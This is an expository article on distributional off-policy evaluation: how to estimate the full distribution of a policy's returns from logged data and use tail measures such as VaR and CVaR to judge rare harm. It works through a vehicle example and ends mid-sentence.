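# Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation: Estimating the Full Range of a Policy's Outcomes from Logged Data, and Its Use in Judging Rare Harm

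## What is off-policy evaluation, and what does a full return distribution add?

Off-policy evaluation predicts how a decision rule would perform, using records of decisions made under a different rule. For example, a hospital with years of treatment records may want to know how its patients would have fared under a new dosing protocol before using it on any patient. Most methods predict only the average outcome. Distributional off-policy evaluation predicts the probability of every possible outcome, including rare and very bad ones. An analyst can use that estimate to compute the average, the spread, or the mean of the worst cases.

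### Decisions, policies and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step, a decision-maker observes a state and chooses an action, and the environment then produces a reward and a new state. "Markov" means that the reward and new state are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. In a medical example from *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the state holds a patient's vital signs and laboratory results, the actions are the available treatments, and the reward is some measure of the patient's health.

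An episode is one complete run of such decisions, for instance one course of treatment, and its number of steps $T$ is the horizon. The return of an episode is the total of its rewards:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The return is a plain sum when $\gamma = 1$, while a smaller $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, which keeps the return finite even when episodes never end. The choice of $\gamma$ matters for safety because discounting can make a return distribution look harmless despite a late disaster. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a loss of 100 that arrives after 100 steps lowers the return by only about 37.

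When an episode has only one step, the problem is called a contextual bandit. Many results appeared first for this case, which is simpler because no action can affect a later state.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. In every off-policy problem, the behaviour policy, $\beta$, produced the logged data, and the target policy, $\pi$, is the one whose outcomes the analyst wants to predict (some papers say "evaluation policy" or "test policy"). The log contains the states, actions and rewards of each episode. Many methods also need the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each logged action. Software can record that probability as it acts, but human decision-makers seldom do.

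Each record contains only the outcome of the action that the behaviour policy took, so a simple average of logged returns describes the behaviour policy. To evaluate the target policy, an analyst has to correct for the difference between the two policies, either by reweighting the episodes or by fitting a model of outcomes.

### Why evaluate from logs, and what the logs must contain

The direct way to learn how a policy performs is to run it, but this can be costly or dangerous, as in automated healthcare (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021, *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*), or unethical (Huang and colleagues). *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (Wu, Uehara and Sun, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car whose passengers want to prepare for the worst plausible travel time as well as the expected one. In all these settings, logs from an earlier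 policy may already exist, and using them exposes nobody to new risk.

The logs can only support a prediction if they have coverage, meaning that they contain what the target policy would do and meet. In its simplest form the condition concerns actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \beta(a \mid s) > 0$$

In each state, the behaviour policy must have had some chance of choosing every action the target policy might take. Chandak and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that these probabilities are all at least some fixed positive number, which the analyst need not know. This rules out probabilities that are positive but arbitrarily close to zero.

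Wu and colleagues state coverage differently because their method fits a model of the return distribution. They can control the model's error on the states and actions in the data, but they need the error to be small on the states and actions that the target policy would visit. They therefore assume that the average squared error there is at most $C$ times the average squared error on the data. A target policy that visits states rarely seen in the log makes $C$ large, which weakens the guarantee.

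Because of the coverage requirement, an analyst can predict a dangerous action's outcomes from data only if someone has already taken that action. If the old protocol never gave the high dose, reweighting the logged data cannot show what that dose does, and any estimate of its effects comes from a model's assumptions.

### A running example

Suppose a vehicle has one decision to make and two actions to choose from. The steady action always returns 6. The fast action returns 7 with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 it ends in an accident that costs 100, for a return of −93. The averages are equal:

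$$0.99 \times 7 + 0.01 \times (-93) = 6.93 - 0.93 = 6$$

An off-policy method that estimates only the mean would, with perfect data, report 6 for both and leave the choice to a coin toss.

The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, keeps the difference. It gives the probability that the return is at or below any value $\nu$:

$$F(\nu) = \Pr(G \le \nu)$$

For the steady action, $F$ is 0 below 6 and 1 from 6 upwards. For the fast action, $F$ is 0 below −93, rises to 0.01 at −93, the return when the accident happens, and stays there until it jumps to 1 at 7.

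Reading the CDF in the other direction gives quantiles. The $\alpha$-quantile is the smallest return at which the CDF reaches $\alpha$, and in work on risk its name is value at risk, or VaR:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = F^{-1}(\alpha) = \min\{\nu : F(\nu) \ge \alpha\}$$

For the fast action, VaR at 5% is 7, because the CDF is 0.01 just below 7 and first exceeds 0.05 at 7. VaR at 1% is −93.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. As a formula it averages all the quantiles up to $\alpha$:

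$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha F^{-1}(u)\, du$$

The worst 5% of fast episodes consist of the 1% that end in an accident and another 4% that return the ordinary 7. Their mean is

$$\frac{0.01 \times (-93) + 0.04 \times 7}{0.05} = \frac{-0.65}{0.05} = -13$$

The worst 1% contain accidents only, so CVaR at 1% is −93.

| | Steady action | Fast action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 |
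| Standard deviation | 0 | about 9.95 |
| VaR at 5% | 6 | 7 |
| VaR at 1% | 6 | −93 |
| CVaR at 5% | 6 | −13 |
| CVaR at 1% | 6 | −93 |

A common shortcut computes CVaR as the average of all returns at or below VaR. For the fast action at 5% that goes wrong: VaR is 7, every return is at or below 7, and the shortcut gives the overall mean of 6. Chandak and colleagues restrict the shortcut to continuous distributions and give a more general formula for distributions with jumps. Written for returns, it is

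$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \sup_g \left\{ g - \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, g - G)\big] \right\}$$

Setting $g = 7$ gives $7 - 20 \times (0.01 \times 100) = -13$, which is correct. Rare accidents tend to produce this kind of jump, so the distinction is worth checking in any software that reports a CVaR.

### What the whole distribution is good for

A risk functional is any single number computed from the return distribution, and different users want different ones. Chandak and colleagues match VaR and CVaR to safety-critical uses, the median and other quantiles to recommendation systems with noisy data, and the variance to robotics, where predictable behaviour matters. An analyst who has estimated the CDF can use it to estimate any of these functionals, or another that nobody had asked for when the work began.

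An accurate CDF estimate also limits the error in functionals computed from it, but an estimate that looks excellent on a graph can still be useless for the tail. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of functionals, the error is at most the largest vertical gap between the estimated and true CDFs times a constant that depends on the functional. If returns lie in a range of width $D$, the constant is $D$ for the mean and $D/\alpha$ for CVaR. In the running example, where $D$ is 100, suppose an analyst overlooks the accidents and believes that the fast action always returns 7. The estimated CDF is then wrong by only 0.01, but the estimated mean is wrong by 1 and the estimated CVaR at 5% is wrong by 20, since it comes out as 7 instead of −13. Both errors are as large as the theorem allows.

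VaR is not in the class, because a tiny change in the CDF can move a quantile across a gap between outcomes. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also notes that a risk estimate can be biased even when the CDF estimate is correct on average, since most functionals are not linear in the CDF.

### Signs and levels

All figures here treat the outcome as a return, so higher is better, harm is in the lower tail, and a lower CVaR is worse. The level $\alpha$ is the fraction of worst episodes considered. Much of the literature on risk uses losses instead, which puts harm in the upper tail, and many authors give the level as the fraction of episodes left out. Under those conventions, the fast action's CVaR of −13 at 5% is written as a CVaR of 13 at 95%.

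Papers do not always keep to one convention. Huang and colleagues introduce CVaR as the expected return in the lowest $\alpha$ fraction of outcomes, but their later formula averages the largest $1-\alpha$ fraction of values, which suits costs. A reader who applied that formula to the fast action's returns at level 0.95 would get 7, the mean of the best 5%. The general CVaR formula in the appendix of Chandak and colleagues has an infimum where returns require a supremum. Taken literally, it gives minus infinity, because the expression being minimized falls without limit as $g$ grows. These notational slips do not affect either paper's main results, but they would matter to anyone copying a formula into code. Running the code on a two-outcome case with a known answer catches most of them.

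### Where the approach came from

Researchers studied the distribution of returns decades before they tried to estimate it from another policy's data. In *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion*, Jaquette (1973) proposed ranking policies by their mean return, breaking ties by the smaller second moment (the mean of the squared return), then by the larger third moment, and so on. He described the criterion as equivalent to slight risk aversion. In the running example, the two actions have the same mean return, so the criterion prefers the steady action, whose mean squared return is 36, to the fast one, whose mean squared return is 135. In *The variance of discounted Markov decision processes*, Sobel (1982) derived formulas for the variance and higher moments of the discounted return, and discussed the obstacles to using the variance formula in algorithms that trade off the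 mean against the standard deviation.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn to act from rewards, researchers have used the return distribution for a different purpose, to improve learning. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) trained a system on Atari video games to predict the distribution of its return at each step, using a relation between the current distribution and the distributions one step later. The system still chose the action with the highest mean return, but predicting the distribution improved its learning, and it achieved the best results to date on a number of games. Wu and colleagues observe that most later work in this line likewise uses the distribution to help maximise the average. Even so, the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes most reinforcement learning algorithms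 as modelling only the expectation.

Off-policy evaluation, meanwhile, had concentrated on the mean, with some work on the variance. Econometricians had estimated whole counterfactual distributions, of wages for example, but their methods did not address sequences of decisions. Research in 2021 brought the two lines of work together. Chandak and colleagues reweighted each logged episode by the ratio of its probability under the target policy to its probability under the logging policy, which let them estimate the target policy's full CDF and put bounds around it. Huang and colleagues, working on one-step problems, combined reweighting with a model of outcomes and proved how fast the error of the estimated CDF shrinks as data accumulate. Their approach was extended to longer episodes in 2022. In 2023, Wu and colleagues built up the return distribution from single logged steps by repeatedly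 fitting a model to the observed reward plus the model's own prediction of the return that follows.

### Randomness in outcomes and uncertainty about the estimate

A return distribution describes how outcomes vary from episode to episode when the policy and the environment stay the same. Bellemare and colleagues stress that it represents this intrinsic randomness rather than a lack of knowledge about the environment. More data will not narrow the distribution, so the fast action would still cause an accident in one episode out of a hundred even if the log held a million episodes.

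More data does narrow the uncertainty about the estimate. With 100 logged fast episodes, the chance of seeing no accident is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, and an analyst who saw none would estimate the CVaR at the 5% level as 7. With 10,000 fast episodes, about 100 accidents would appear, and the estimated accident probability would typically be off by a tenth of a percentage point. An estimate can also be uncertain when the returns themselves don't vary. The steady action always returns 6, but three logged episodes that all returned 6 would be weak evidence of that.

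The two are easy to confuse because both involve small percentages and both can appear as a spread on a graph. Chandak and colleagues compute 95% confidence bounds for CVaR, among other quantities. The 95% describes how often their procedure gives bounds that contain the true value, while the CVaR level determines which episodes are averaged, and an analyst can change each independently. Some Bayesian methods also produce a probability distribution over the policy's mean return, which can be mistaken for the return distribution. For the fast action, the distribution over the mean would narrow around 6 as the log grew, while the return distribution would keep its two spikes, at −93 and 7.

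## Why can a good average hide an unsafe policy, and which tail measure should be used?

An average hides harm when the returns from ordinary episodes are high enough to offset the bad ones. This is how the fast action in the running example matches the steady action's mean of 6. Suppose a more reckless action has an ordinary return of 8.5, with an accident that subtracts 100 from the return in 2% of episodes. Its mean is 6.5, so ranking by the mean puts it first, although it causes twice as many accidents as the fast action.

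Tail measures limit this exchange by giving ordinary episodes less weight or none. They weight episodes differently, so the choice of measure can reverse how policies rank.

### The candidates

A third action, the lucky action, helps distinguish the measures. It returns 5 with probability 0.99 and 105 with probability 0.01, so its mean is also 6.

| | Steady | Fast | Lucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 | 6 |
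| Variance | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Probability of a return at or below 0 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| VaR at 5% | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| CVaR at 5% | 6 | −13 | 5 |
| Distortion measure (square root) | 6 | −3 | about 5.5 |
| Worst case | 6 | −93 | 5 |

The fast and lucky actions have the same variance, because a rare windfall raises variance as much as a rare accident does. Variance therefore measures how predictable outcomes are, but it is a poor measure of harm.

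The probability of crossing a harm threshold $c$ is $F(c)$, and it is the easiest of these numbers to explain to people outside the field. But it does not depend on severity, so the fast action scores 1% whether an accident lowers the return by 100 or by 10,000.

VaR at 5% ranks the fast action first, because all its accidents fall within the worst 5% of episodes and VaR depends only on where that 5% ends. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020), a paper on learning from demonstrations, lists this as one of VaR's problems when catastrophes are rare. At 1% or lower, VaR falls to −93, but an analyst would need to know roughly how rare the accidents are to choose such a level.

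The fast action's CVaR is $7 - 1/\alpha$ at any level $\alpha$ from 1% upwards. It equals the mean at 100% and falls to 5 at 50%. At every level below 100% it is lower than the steady action's 6, so the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of $\alpha$. However, CVaR averages within the tail, so an action that returned −13 in 5% of episodes and 7 in the rest would have the same CVaR at 5% as the fast action, even though its worst outcome is much milder.

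Distortion measures generalise CVaR. They take a weighted average of all the quantiles,

$$\rho(F) = \int_0^1 w(u)\, F^{-1}(u)\, du$$

where the weights $w(u)$ are never negative and integrate to 1. Constant weights give the mean. Weights of $1/\alpha$ up to $\alpha$ and zero afterwards give CVaR, and putting all the weight at the single point $\alpha$ gives VaR. The table uses $w(u) = 1/(2\sqrt{u})$, an instance of what insurers call the proportional hazard measure. It raises the weight on the worst 1% of episodes from 0.01 to $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, so the fast action scores $0.1 \times (-93) + 0.9 \times 7 = -3$. Unlike CVaR, this measure gives some weight to every episode. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, propose axioms for rational risk assessment in robotics, and distortion measures are the class that satisfies them.

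The worst case is the most cautious measure. It does not depend on how likely the accident is, so an accident once in a billion episodes would give the same −93. It also depends entirely on the outcome that a log is least likely to contain.

For most safety judgements, a sensible report would give CVaR at two or three levels together with the probability of crossing an agreed harm threshold. The probability measures how often harm happens, and CVaR measures how bad it is.

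### Coherence, and why VaR fails it

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a measure of financial risk should have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. The properties translate to returns as follows, where a higher score $\rho$ means a safer policy.

Monotonicity means that if one return is at least as high as another in every possible case, its score is at least as high. The popular score "mean minus a penalty for variance" violates this. For example, an action that returns 6 with probability 0.99 and 106 with probability 0.01 never does worse than the steady action, which always returns 6. Its mean is 7 and its variance is 99, so with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of variance it scores −2.9, while the steady action scores 6.

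Translation means that adding a fixed amount $c$ to every return adds $c$ to the score, so the score is in the same units as the return.

Positive homogeneity means that multiplying every return by a positive number multiplies the score by the same number, so switching from dollars to cents doesn't change any ranking. Variance also lacks this property, since doubling the returns quadruples it. Of the four properties, this is the easiest to dispute, because a loss twice as large may be more than twice as bad. *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse decision processes, describes convex risk measures, a wider class that satisfies a weaker condition in place of this property and the next one.

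The fourth property concerns sums. For losses it is subadditivity: the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks. For returns the inequality turns round:

$$\rho(G_1 + G_2) \ge \rho(G_1) + \rho(G_2)$$

VaR fails this test. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet takes the fast action once, and accidents are independent. Each vehicle's VaR at the 5% level is 7. With five vehicles, the chance of at least one accident is 4.9%, so the VaR of the fleet's total return is still 35, the return with no accidents. With six vehicles, the chance rises to 5.9% and the fleet's VaR drops to −58, although the six separate VaRs add up to 42. An assessor who only added up the individual VaRs would have found no sign of harm.

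CVaR is subadditive in this example, since the fleet's CVaR at 5% is about −61, which is no worse than the −78 obtained by adding the six vehicles' separate values of −13. The shortcut that averages all returns at or below VaR fails again, because it gives 6 for each vehicle, or 36 in total, but about −60.5 for the fleet. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* ("expected shortfall" is another name for CVaR) uses an example with discrete outcomes to prove that neither VaR nor this shortcut is subadditive in general. Kisiala (2015) notes in *Conditional Value-at-Risk* that VaR is subadditive for normally distributed losses. According to *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, textbooks tend to use such examples, which leads readers to think that VaR is always subadditive.

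How much this should count against VaR depends on how it is used. Acerbi and Tasche, in *Expected Shortfall*, refuse to call an incoherent measure a risk measure, and compare such a measure to an incoherent measure of temperature. That position suits a bank or a fleet operator, which must combine risks from many sources. One policy in one vehicle involves no such combining, and the more serious problem with VaR there is that it gives 7 for an action that crashes.

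### How an error in the CDF reaches the risk estimate

The bound of Huang and colleagues on the error in a risk estimate applies to functionals that are Lipschitz. A functional is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, for any two CDFs,

$$|\rho(\hat F) - \rho(F)| \le L \,\sup_\nu |\hat F(\nu) - F(\nu)|$$

The constant is the exchange rate between errors in probability and errors in the reported risk. The constants already given for the mean and CVaR, $D$ and $D/\alpha$, take only a few lines to derive. Let the returns lie between $a$ and $b = a + D$, and let the estimated CDF be wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere. The mean can be written as

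$$\mathbb{E}[G] = b - \int_a^b F(\nu)\, d\nu$$

The integral runs over a width of $D$, and the curve inside it is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, so the mean is wrong by at most $D\varepsilon$. In the general CVaR formula, the expected shortfall below a level $g$ is also an area under the CDF, which gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \sup_{a \le g \le b} \left\{ g - \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_a^g F(\nu)\, d\nu \right\}$$

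The expression in braces is wrong by at most $D\varepsilon/\alpha$ for every $g$, so its maximum over $g$ has the same error bound. The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because CVaR averages over only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For example, when $\alpha = 0.05$, a misplaced probability of 0.01 is a fifth of the probability being averaged.

With $D = 100$, guaranteeing the mean to within one point requires a CDF accurate to 0.01. The same guarantee for CVaR at 5% requires a CDF accurate to 0.0005. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, 20 times the accuracy takes 400 times the data. These are worst-case figures, and actual estimates can be more accurate, but in general a smaller $\alpha$ gives catastrophes more weight and makes the estimate less certain.

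$D$ has to be the range of the whole return. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and an episode has 100 undiscounted steps, $D$ is 100.

For the variance, Huang and colleagues prove a constant of $3D^2$, which is looser than it needs to be. Writing $\mu$ and $\hat\mu$ for the two means, and measuring returns from the lowest possible value, the difference between the variances is the integral of $(F - \hat F)(2\nu - \mu - \hat\mu)$ from 0 to $D$, and this is never more than $D^2\varepsilon$. If an analyst overlooks the fast action's accidents, the variance comes out as 0 instead of 99, against a bound of 100. (Their constant for the mean plus $\lambda$ times the variance, $1 + 3\lambda D^2$, should begin with $D$ by their own rule for adding functionals.)

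The probability of crossing a fixed threshold has a constant of 1, the smallest of all, because it is a point on the CDF. VaR, the worst case and the square-root distortion measure have no finite constant. An analyst who estimates the fast action's accident probability as 0.0099 instead of 0.01 gets a VaR at 1% of 7 instead of −93. For the square-root measure, missing an accident that has probability $p$ and lowers the outcome by 100 creates an error of $100\sqrt{p}$, which is 10 when $p$ is 0.01 and still 1 when $p$ is 0.0001. The square-root measure is coherent, so a coherent measure can still be hard to estimate.

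In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, Shapiro and Li (2026) use this sensitivity to argue for VaR. They mix a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an extreme value into a distribution and show that, when losses have no upper limit, this can shift a large class of coherent measures by any amount, however small $\varepsilon$ is. VaR shifts little as long as $\varepsilon$ is below the VaR level. This is a practical concern for logged data. If one of 10,000 steady episodes contains a recording error of 1,000 points, the estimated CVaR at 5% falls by 2, while VaR stays at 6.

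In a safety assessment, though, the extreme value may be real. The fast action's accident rate could rise from 1% to almost 5% without changing its VaR at 5%. Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors consider CVaR's sensitivity to large losses an advantage. Keeping CVaR and checking the worst records by hand deals with bad data without discarding real accidents.

### Risk of the whole return, or risk at each step

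The measures so far apply to the return of a whole episode. One can also reassess risk at each step, and the two approaches can disagree. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, give a small example with CVaR at 10%. From the starting state A, an agent receives a return of 2 with probability 0.9 and moves to state B with probability 0.1. At B it can take a safe option that returns 0, or a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

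The worst 10% of episodes that start at A are exactly the ones that reach B. Their mean return is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-2) = 0.7$ if the agent plans to gamble at B and 0 if it plans to play safe, so the gamble looks better from A. Once the agent is at B, the worst 10% of the remaining outcomes is the −2, so the gamble has a CVaR of −2, compared with 0 for the safe option. An agent that recomputes the 10% CVaR at B therefore abandons its plan to gamble and plays safe.

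The safe option is better at B and equal everywhere else, yet it is worse from A. This violates time consistency, which *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) defines as the requirement that if one prospect is less risky than another in every state at the next stage, it should also be less risky now.

Gagne and Dayan describe two ways to restore consistency. In the precommitted approach, the agent keeps to the risk of the whole return as seen from the start. The level then has to change along the way, and at B it becomes 100%, because every episode that reaches B already belongs to the worst 10%. The other approach is nested risk, which applies the measure to the last step, then to the step before it, and so on back to the start:

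$$\rho\big(R_0 + \rho(R_1 + \rho(R_2 + \cdots))\big)$$

Nesting can make an agent extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan extend the example so that a return of −5 lies at the end of several unlikely moves, with a probability of 0.001 from B and 0.0001 from A. At each move the worst 10% contains only the path towards −5, so A is also valued at −5, and the nested agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid it. In their simulated grid, an agent gets 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left and −15 for falling off the bottom. At a CVaR level of 18%, the precommitted agent heads right from every position, the agent that applies CVaR afresh turns back after being knocked off course, and the nested agent gives up at the start.

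Off-policy evaluation of nested risk requires more information than the return distribution contains. Suppose the fast action's accidents happen in two stages. The vehicle skids in 10% of episodes, and 10% of skids end in an accident. The return distribution is the same as before, so its CVaR at 5% is still −13. Nested CVaR at 5% is −93, because the worst 5% after a skid contains only accidents and the worst 5% at the start contains only skids. An analyst who wants nested risk must therefore also estimate what follows from each state. Choosing another measure seldom avoids this problem. Shapiro and Li cite a result that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, only the mean and the worst case give the same value whether applied to the whole return or step by step.

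Whole-return risk is usually the better choice for judging a fixed policy before deployment because it shows what fraction of episodes end badly. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) recommends nested measures for their consistency but acknowledges that they are hard to interpret. However, a whole-return figure can hide poor behaviour in states that the policy rarely reaches, as the gamble at B shows. If a driver could take over after a skid, the risk from that point on is worth estimating separately.

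### Would the mean suffice if the reward priced harm correctly?

A critic may reply that tail measures only compensate for a flaw in the reward. If the fast action looks acceptable on average, the reward may penalize accidents too lightly. With a penalty of $c$ per accident, the fast action's mean is $7 - 0.01c$, which is below the steady action's 6 when $c$ exceeds 100. At a penalty of 1,000, the mean is −3, which reveals the problem without a tail measure.

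Expected utility theory supports the critic. Under its axioms, a consistent decision-maker ranks options by the mean of some utility, and the remaining task is to find that utility. CVaR violates one of the axioms, independence, which requires that mixing the same third outcome into two options leaves their order unchanged. In Gagne and Dayan's example, both plans share the 90% chance of returning 2, yet that shared part reverses their CVaR ranking. Distortion measures have a different axiomatic basis, the dual theory of choice, which replaces independence with another condition, but this won't persuade someone who finds independence compelling.

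Even under the critic's assumptions, the mean return may not be enough. Utility may be a curved function of the total return, for example because a second injury to the same patient is worse than the first. Expected utility then depends on the whole return distribution. But if each harmful event carries the same agreed penalty, the critic is right, and the decision should be based on the mean return.

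People often disagree about how large a penalty to assign to an accident. If one party sets it at 50 and another at 1,000, the fast action's mean is 6.5 for the first and −3 for the second, so they rank the actions differently. An estimated distribution lets each party apply their own penalty to the same 1% chance of an accident. CVaR reduces the dependence on the penalty but doesn't remove it. The fast action's CVaR at 5% is $7 - 0.2c$, where $c$ is the penalty. This is below the other action's 6 for any penalty above 5, and it leads to the same choice as a mean with the penalty multiplied by 20. CVaR therefore protects against a penalty that is set far too low. But it also rejects the fast action when an accident is only a scrape that deserves a penalty of 20, although most people would then accept the risk for the extra point per trip.

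Regulators may also set limits that apply however large the benefit. Under a rule of at most one accident per 1,000 trips, the fast action exceeds the limit by a factor of ten, whatever its mean reward. Huang and colleagues mention work on maximising the expected reward subject to a limit on variance or CVaR. Under suitable conditions, such a limit is mathematically equivalent to a penalty with some weight, but the weight follows from the limit and changes with the set of available policies. Ordinary off-policy evaluation can check a limit on accident frequency, because an accident rate is the mean of a quantity that is 1 after an accident and 0 otherwise. The full distribution becomes useful when severity also matters, or when nobody has fixed the threshold in advance.

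Averages are harder to rely on when a loss is irreversible. Gains and losses can even out over many trips only if the vehicle stays in service. If any accident ends service, a vehicle that keeps taking the fast action has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trips. An expected-utility theorist would answer that the loss from the accident should include all the returns the vehicle can no longer earn, which is correct in principle. In practice, logged episodes often stop at the accident, so their returns, and the mean computed from them, leave out that future loss.

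### Harm has to appear in the return

Every measure in this section depends only on the return, so none of them reflects harm that the reward leaves out. If the vehicle's reward counted only speed, the fast action would return 7 with or without an accident, and its CVaR would be 7 at every level. A larger log would make the CVaR estimate more precise but would not make it reflect accidents.

The return can also hide harm when the reward includes a penalty for it. If the penalty for an injury is 20, a trip that earns 27 and injures a passenger returns 7, the same as an uneventful trip. The lower tail of such a return contains the least profitable episodes, which may not be the most harmful. A minimum CVaR requirement has a related weakness. Because of the translation property, a bonus of 20 on every episode would raise the fast action's CVaR at 5% from −13 to 7 without preventing any accidents.

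A separate return for harm avoids both problems. If $c_t \ge 0$ is the harm at step $t$, define

$$H = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t$$

$H$ has a minus sign so that higher values are still better, and no discount factor so that late harm counts in full. An analyst can estimate the distribution of $H$ from the same log with the same importance weights, because the weights depend on the actions, not the rewards. In the running example, with a harm of 100 per accident, the CVaR of $H$ at 5% is −20 for the fast action and 0 for the steady one, and a bonus for speed changes neither number.

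The log still has to record the harm. If a hospital finds an injury a week after the trip, the injury will be missing from $H$ unless someone links the hospital's record to that episode.

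## How can logged episodes be reweighted to give the whole distribution?

An analyst can use one policy's log to evaluate another by counting some episodes more heavily than others. If the target policy would produce a certain kind of episode five times as often as the behaviour policy, each logged episode of that kind counts five times. This technique, called importance sampling, is much older than distributional evaluation. Chandak and colleagues apply it to the CDF instead of the mean, and call the result the universal off-policy estimator, or UnO.

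### The importance weight

The weight of an episode is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Both probabilities include factors that the analyst doesn't know, such as the chance of each new state. But these factors depend on the environment and are the same under both policies, so they cancel. Only the action probabilities remain:

$$W_i = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(A_t \mid S_t)}{\beta(A_t \mid S_t)}$$

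The analyst therefore needs no model of the environment, and the environment does not have to be Markov. Chandak and colleagues prove that the method also works when the state is partly hidden, provided the log includes the actual probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. A log can also mix episodes from several behaviour policies, with each episode weighted using the probabilities of the policy that produced it. If nobody recorded the probabilities, the analyst can estimate them from the data, but any errors carry over into the weights.

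In the running example, suppose the behaviour policy takes the fast action 10% of the time and the target policy takes it 50% of the time. A fast episode then has a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and a steady episode has a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.556$. The expected weight is $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 0.556 = 1$, as it always is when the log has coverage.

### From weights to a CDF

The target policy's CDF at $\nu$ is the total probability of all episodes $h$ whose return $g(h)$ is at or below $\nu$. Multiplying and dividing by the behaviour policy's probabilities gives

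$$F(\nu) = \sum_h \Pr\nolimits_\beta(h)\, \frac{\Pr_\pi(h)}{\Pr_\beta(h)}\, \mathbf{1}\{g(h) \le \nu\} = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[W\, \mathbf{1}\{G \le \nu\}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is an average over episodes of the behaviour policy, which is what the log contains. Replacing the expectation with the average over $n$ logged episodes gives the UnO estimator:

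$$\hat F(\nu) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\, \mathbf{1}\{G_i \le \nu\}$$

An analyst sorts the episodes by return, gives each a probability of $W_i/n$, and adds up the probabilities from the lowest return to the highest.

At any single threshold, this is an ordinary off-policy estimate of a mean. *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification* (2026) describes the target as an off-policy Bernoulli mean, the mean of a quantity that is either 0 or 1. The weights do not depend on $\nu$, so the same weights work at every threshold. Chandak and colleagues prove that $\hat F(\nu)$ is unbiased for every $\nu$, and that its largest error over all $\nu$ shrinks to zero as the log grows.

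The older practice is to multiply each return by its weight and average the products, which corrects only the mean. In the example, the products are 3.33 for a steady episode, 35 for an uneventful fast episode and −465 for an accident. Their expected value is 6, the correct mean, but the target policy never produces those returns. The accident also keeps its logged frequency of 0.1%, although its frequency under the target policy is 0.5%. UnO instead uses the weights to change the probabilities of the original returns.

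Suppose a log of 1,000 one-step episodes happens to match the expected counts exactly:

| Return | Episodes | Weight | Estimated probability | Estimated CDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −93 | 1 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 900 | 0.556 | 0.500 | 0.505 |
| 7 | 99 | 5 | 0.495 | 1 |

The mean is the sum of each return times its estimated probability, which comes to 6. It is identical to the result of the older method, so an analyst who wants the whole distribution gives up nothing on the mean. The estimated CDF first reaches 5% at a return of 6, so the 5% quantile is 6. CVaR follows from the general formula, with the estimated quantile $\hat q$ in place of $g$:

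$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \hat q - \frac{1}{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{W_i}{n} \max(0,\, \hat q - G_i)$$

At 5% this gives $6 - 20 \times 0.005 \times 99 = -3.9$. The same calculation without weights gives about 4.0, the CVaR of the behaviour policy.

### When the log holds no accident

Most logs will not match the expected counts. The probability that an episode in this log is fast and ends in an accident is $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, so the chance that 1,000 episodes contain no such accident is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. In that case, the estimated probability of harm is exactly zero.

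| Accidents in the log | Chance | Estimated probability of harm | Estimated CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 37% | 0.005 | −3.9 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.010 | −13.8 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 0.015 or more | −23.7 or lower |

The estimate of the probability is unbiased, since its average over all possible logs is 0.005, but an estimate from a single log can be far off. More than a third of the time the target policy looks perfectly safe, and about a quarter of the time it looks at least twice as dangerous as it is.

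Estimates of risk measures that are not linear in the CDF can be biased even when the CDF estimate is unbiased. For the plug-in CVaR, any bias is optimistic, because the general formula takes the maximum over $g$ of an expression that is linear in the CDF, and the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages. In this example, the bias is negligible at the 5% level because the estimated quantile is almost always 6. It is large at 0.5%, where the true CVaR is −93 but the estimate is 6 whenever the log has no accident and −93 otherwise, so its average is about −57.

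A common summary of how much a weighted log is worth is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative:

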